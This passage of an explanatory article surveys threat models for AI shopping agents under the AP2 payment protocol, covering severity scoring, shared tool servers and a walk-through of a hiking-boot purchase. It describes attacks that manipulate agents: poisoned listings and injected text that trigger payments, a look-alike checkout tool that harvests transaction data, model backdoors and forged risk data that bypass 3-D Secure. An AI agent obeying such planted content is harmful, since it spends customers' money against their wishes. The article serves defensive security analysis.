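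They also list eighteen attacker capabilities. Fourteen are forms of access, such as control of a signing key, and four are forms of knowledge, such as knowing which model the agent runs. An attacker has one or more of six goals: to cause an unauthorised payment, change what the user signs, use a permission beyond its scope, obtain private data, deny that a genuine purchase was made, or block a legitimate one.

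Combining these gave them 48 threats in five families. Ten threats corrupt the information used to create a mandate, 9 make a signature seem to come from the wrong party, and 13 exploit the software and directories that AP2 relies on. Another 9 break the link between an approval and its transaction, and 7 leave gaps in the records.

The researchers rated eight of the 48 threats high in at least one type of deployment. Three made up the attack that raised a camera buyer's limit from $50 to $80: a change to an agent's instructions, poisoned context, and a manipulated tool result. A fourth is the downgrade to AP2 version 0.1. Of the other four, two arise from tool servers shared by several parties, one from a credential provider that serves many merchants, and one from false risk data.

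As a check, they ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to apply an older threat-modelling method, once for each of five deployments. Its 124 results at least partly covered 32 of the catalogue's 48 threats and included no new ones. Two outside annotators examined the 16 it missed, and the final verdict was that all 16 were valid and distinct. This suggests that a conventional analysis would miss about a third of the catalogue. The absence of new threats is weaker evidence that the catalogue is complete, because the tool worked from the researchers' own description of AP2.

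### Scoring poisoned context

Aviv and colleagues rated each threat with version 0.5 of the Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which averages two scores out of ten. The first is the CVSS score, the standard measure of severity for software flaws. The second is the sum of ten agentic factors, such as autonomy and tool use, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1.

Poisoned context has a CVSS score of 8.3, partly because an attacker can do it over a network without any special privileges. Its agentic score is 6.5. It gets a full point each for unpredictable behaviour, planning, awareness of context and opaque reasoning, half a point for each of five other factors, and nothing for self-modification. The researchers multiply the average by 0.97 because they have a working demonstration but no reports of real attacks:

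(8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 7.178, which rounds to 7.2

High starts at 7.0, so poisoned context only just qualifies.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, chose equal weights on the principle that the flaw and the agent around it matter equally. This judgement has some odd results. Reusing an old mandate has a CVSS score of 8.9, higher than poisoned context, but its agentic score with a single shopping agent is only 4.0. Equal weighting lowers its final score to 6.3, or Medium, although a customer who pays twice is unlikely to care how little the agent's reasoning contributed. A flaw with a CVSS score of 10 and no agentic factors would score 4.9.

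OWASP dropped the average in version 0.8, from March 2026. The newer formula starts with the CVSS score and lets the agentic factors close part of the gap to 10:

score = CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (agentic score ÷ 10) × 0.97

With the same inputs, poisoned context scores 9.4 and the reused mandate 9.3. The comparison is approximate because OWASP also changed the list of factors slightly. Both are now rated Critical, and OWASP advises treating scores within a band as equivalent. The new formula avoids making a severe flaw look mild, but it helps developers less in deciding which severe flaw to fix first.

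Neither formula estimates the financial loss from an attack. Unpredictable behaviour raises the score of poisoned context, even though it can mean that the attack often fails. The false product claims that Louck and colleagues tested worked in about 1% of trials on one model and 73% on another.

An estimate in dollars may be more useful to an agent provider. Suppose a provider handles a million purchases a month and 1 in 1,000 involves a hostile listing. If the attack works 40% of the time and costs the customer $30, the monthly loss is $12,000. If 1 purchase in 100,000 results in a duplicate $140 payment, the monthly loss from duplicates is $1,400. These numbers are invented, and a provider's own figures might change which loss is larger.

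The researchers also tested whether other people would reach the same ratings by having eight experts, half from universities and half from industry, score 15 threats each. Together, the experts covered 25 of the 48 threats. Their scores gave the original severity band in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%). Agreement was 0.984 out of 1 by Gwet's AC2 and 0.802 by Krippendorff's alpha, which had a wide 95% interval of 0.520 to 0.978.

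This is fairly good evidence that experts apply the rubric consistently, but little evidence that the rubric is right, because the experts filled in the same factors and the researchers applied the same formula to their answers.

### How a shared tool server changes the risk

A protocol can be more or less safe depending on how companies deploy it. Aviv and colleagues compare five arrangements: one agent on each side, one agent on each side with separate tool servers, several agents on each side, a marketplace, and a tool server that both sides share. The tools use the Model Context Protocol, a common way for agents to call outside software.

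Suppose the boot shop and its main competitor sell through the same payments platform. Shopping agents, merchants' agents and the credential provider all reach their tools through one shared layer, and the competitor runs one of the servers on it. The competitor registers a tool called `checkout.quote_v2`, which resembles the genuine `checkout.quote`. Some agents call it by mistake. It returns correct prices, so nobody notices, but each request gives the competitor the transaction number, the amount and a reference to the customer's payment credential.

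The competitor then calls the credential provider's tools with a live transaction number. The provider receives the request through a recognised channel and answers it without checking that the caller is entitled to use those tools. If the two sides had separate tool servers, the competitor wouldn't receive the shopping agents' requests.

The researchers propose fixing this by tying each tool name to one server at the start of the session and having callers sign every request with their identity, role and transaction number. The credential provider would check that signature instead of trusting the channel.

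A platform that serves many merchants has a similar weakness if it stores all their payment tokens together. In another demonstration, a small merchant submits transaction references through its own legitimate connection and receives a token belonging to a rival's customer. The stored token has no label identifying the merchant it was for. Adding that label and checking it on every request would prevent this.

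Adding agents can also raise the risk. For example, reusing a mandate scores slightly higher with several agents than with one, because the factor for interaction between agents rises from 0 to 1.

Companies can't yet rely on software to find all these threats. The study's own scanner detected all six on the shared-server test system but missed poisoned context on the multi-agent system.

### Twelve paths between layers

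Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, took a broader view in April. They drew on 142 papers, protocol documents and reports about agents in commerce and finance. For each pair of layers, such as the model and the payment, they asked whether a failure in one could cause harm in the other while bypassing the second layer's own defences. This produced twelve attack paths, most of which have a rough equivalent in card payments:

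| Path | What happens | Possible card equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to transaction | Injected text triggers a signed payment | A hidden line makes the agent buy the poor boots |
| Tool to reasoning | False data leads to a bad decision | A stock tool hides the cheaper pair |
| Tool to transaction | A tool changes the payment after a sound decision | A checkout tool swaps the delivery address |
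| Prompt to key | Injected text makes the agent misuse a key | The agent types the card number into another site |
| Supply chain to integrity | A malicious plug-in alters transactions | A browser extension changes orders |
| Model to authorisation | A backdoor in the model defeats a spending check | The same, if a model performs the check |
| Agent to market | One agent exploits another in a negotiation | A seller's agent talks up the price |
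| Identity to market | Fake identities build up trust | Fake shops praise one another |
| Collusion to escrow | Dishonest assessors release money held for a deal | No close equivalent |
| Data feed to holdings | Small errors add up over time | A repeat order costs slightly more each month |
| Negotiation to compliance | Split payments avoid reporting rules | Split purchases avoid a 3-D Secure challenge |
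| Regulation to integrity | A gap in the rules allows money laundering | A thief resells goods that an agent bought |

The researchers consider the first three paths and the malicious plug-in the most immediate risks. They treat the model backdoor and the regulatory gap as speculative because they found little direct evidence for either.

The two tool paths need different defences. If a tool supplies false data about the boots, the agent can compare it with another source. That comparison won't help if a tool changes the order after the agent has decided, but comparing the signed basket with the agent's decision will.

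Mao and colleagues focus on blockchain payments and leave traditional payment systems largely to future work. Card payments are easier to reverse, so the customer may lose less, but a chargeback only moves the loss to someone else.

They also identify a risk that limits on individual agents can't control. Many agents use the same few models, so they may all make the same mistake. Suppose a false claim works on a popular model, and agents buy the poor boots for 10,000 customers overnight. Each order is small and within its limit, and each issuer sees only its own customers. The marketplace, the agent provider or the card network could notice the sudden rise and pause sales, so at least one of them should watch for it.

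### Adding card networks and issuers

In one of the eight high-rated AP2 threats, a thief with a stolen card number uses their own shopping agent to get past 3-D Secure. AP2's sample code lets the agent attach risk information to a payment, and nobody checks where it came from. The thief reports a low risk score and claims that the cardholder has already completed a challenge. The credential provider then releases a token, and the payment processor skips 3-D Secure.

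Aviv and colleagues demonstrated this on their own test system and did not measure what a real issuer would do. The card system offers partial protection, because a false claim can't create the cryptographic value that 3-D Secure returns after a real authentication. An issuer could notice the missing value and decline the payment or ask for a challenge. If it approves the payment anyway, the merchant will probably bear the loss. The better fix is for the processor to accept risk information only if an authorised source has signed it, which would exclude claims from the thief's agent.

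The issuer's own controls look for different signs of trouble. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* simulates five scenarios: a compromised agent, an impostor, misuse of delegated authority, attempts to exceed the agent's permission, and abnormal behaviour. Its method combines detection of unusual spending with explicit checks on what the agent may do. This should work well against an agent that suddenly buys ten gift cards, but it is much less likely to catch a manipulated agent that buys one ordinary pair of boots.

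An issuer would do better if it knew that an agent was involved, what limits the customer had set, and how much the agent had spent through other cards, but it currently may not know any of these. EMVCo may develop an agent indicator that could show an agent's involvement, and its proposed Intent Services could supply the limits and the spending, though both would need protection themselves.

### One purchase through the whole model

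Suppose a customer wants waterproof hiking boots in size 9 for less than $150 and won't be there to approve the order. A large marketplace sells a good pair for $110. Another seller there offers a poor pair for $140 and writes in its listing that the $110 boots have sold out. Suppose also that all the main controls are in place.

1. The customer sets the limits. The agent drafts a mandate for one pair at up to $150 from this marketplace. The trusted surface compares the draft with the price the customer typed and would reject a higher maximum. The customer may still have chosen a looser limit than necessary, and AP2 has no standard field for "waterproof".
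2. The agent finds the marketplace. It requires an exact match for the web address and the protocol version, which stops a look-alike server. An attacker who has broken into the real site would still get through.
3. The agent reads the listings. The part that reads them has no access to the card or the signing key, so hidden text can't make it leak either one. It can still believe that the good boots have sold out.
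4. The agent checks the stock with the marketplace's own tool. If the marketplace counts the stock itself, the lie fails here. If its figures are out of date, the agent may wrongly conclude that the seller is right.
5. The marketplace signs a basket with the $140 boots. Ordinary software compares it with the listing and would reject a higher price or an extra pair of socks. The basket passes because the poor boots really do cost $140.
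6. The agent signs the order. Code outside the model checks the limits before using the key, and includes a one-time number from the credential provider so that nobody can reuse the approval. The order is within the limits.
7. The credential provider releases a token for $140 at this marketplace and marks the mandate as used in the same step. A second order would fail. AP2 keeps card data away from the shopping agent, so there is no card number there to steal. The provider can't judge the boots because it sees only a hash of the basket.
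8. The processor and the acquirer take the payment. The processor ignores unsigned risk information, and the acquirer pays the account in its contract with the marketplace. The dishonest seller has a valid marketplace account and will get its share.
9. The card network checks the token and its cryptogram, and the issuer checks the account and the spending pattern. A $140 order from a well-known marketplace looks normal, so the issuer approves it without a challenge.
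10. The boots arrive. The agent's log contains the false claim, which could help the customer in a dispute, although it's often unsettled who would bear the loss. But the customer never saw the $110 pair and may not know there is anything to dispute.

The controls have prevented card theft, a duplicate order, a changed basket and any charge above $150, but if the stock check fails, the customer pays $30 too much for poor boots.

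Several changes could reduce that remaining risk. The customer could set a limit of $115, but then the agent would buy nothing if the good boots really had sold out. The agent could ask for confirmation whenever it passes over a cheaper match, but this would interrupt many legitimate purchases. The customer could also approve every final order, but to reveal the problem, the approval screen would have to show the cheaper pair alongside the $140 pair, with the agent's reason for rejecting the cheaper one and the source of that reason.

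### Company cards and the claim that delegation is old

A sceptic could reply that none of this needs a new threat model. Office assistants have spent their employers' money for decades, and companies manage the risk with card limits, receipts and a manager's approval. Human assistants also fall for fake invoices and false sales claims. One who read that the $110 boots had sold out might well have bought the $140 pair.

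Much of this is right, and the controls for agents borrow from it. A token with a $150 limit resembles a company card with a low limit. Separating the part of the agent that reads listings from the part that pays resembles the common rule that the employee who chooses a supplier shouldn't also approve the payment. Mao and colleagues accept that autonomous payment isn't new either, and cite earlier research on software agents that could pay. In their view, the new part is combining it with language models' open-ended reasoning, untrusted tools and attacks in ordinary language.

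AI agents differ most from human assistants in scale. Deceiving 10,000 human assistants means persuading people with different habits and suspicions, and a failed attempt may lead someone to call the police. But a listing that a dishonest seller has refined against one popular shopping agent may work on all of that agent's customers. Copies of an agent can also spend from the same budget at the same time.

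Companies also have more control over a human assistant than customers have over an agent. A company can train the assistant, ask what happened and dismiss them for dishonesty. A customer usually can't inspect the agent's instructions or logs, and the agent's provider may disclaim liability for what the agent buys.

The sceptic's case would be stronger if agents resisted false claims better than people do, as some models may already do in narrow tests. The threat model would then require less protection around the agent's choices, but it would still require the atomic checks and the signed risk information, because the flaws these address don't depend on how well the agent reasons.
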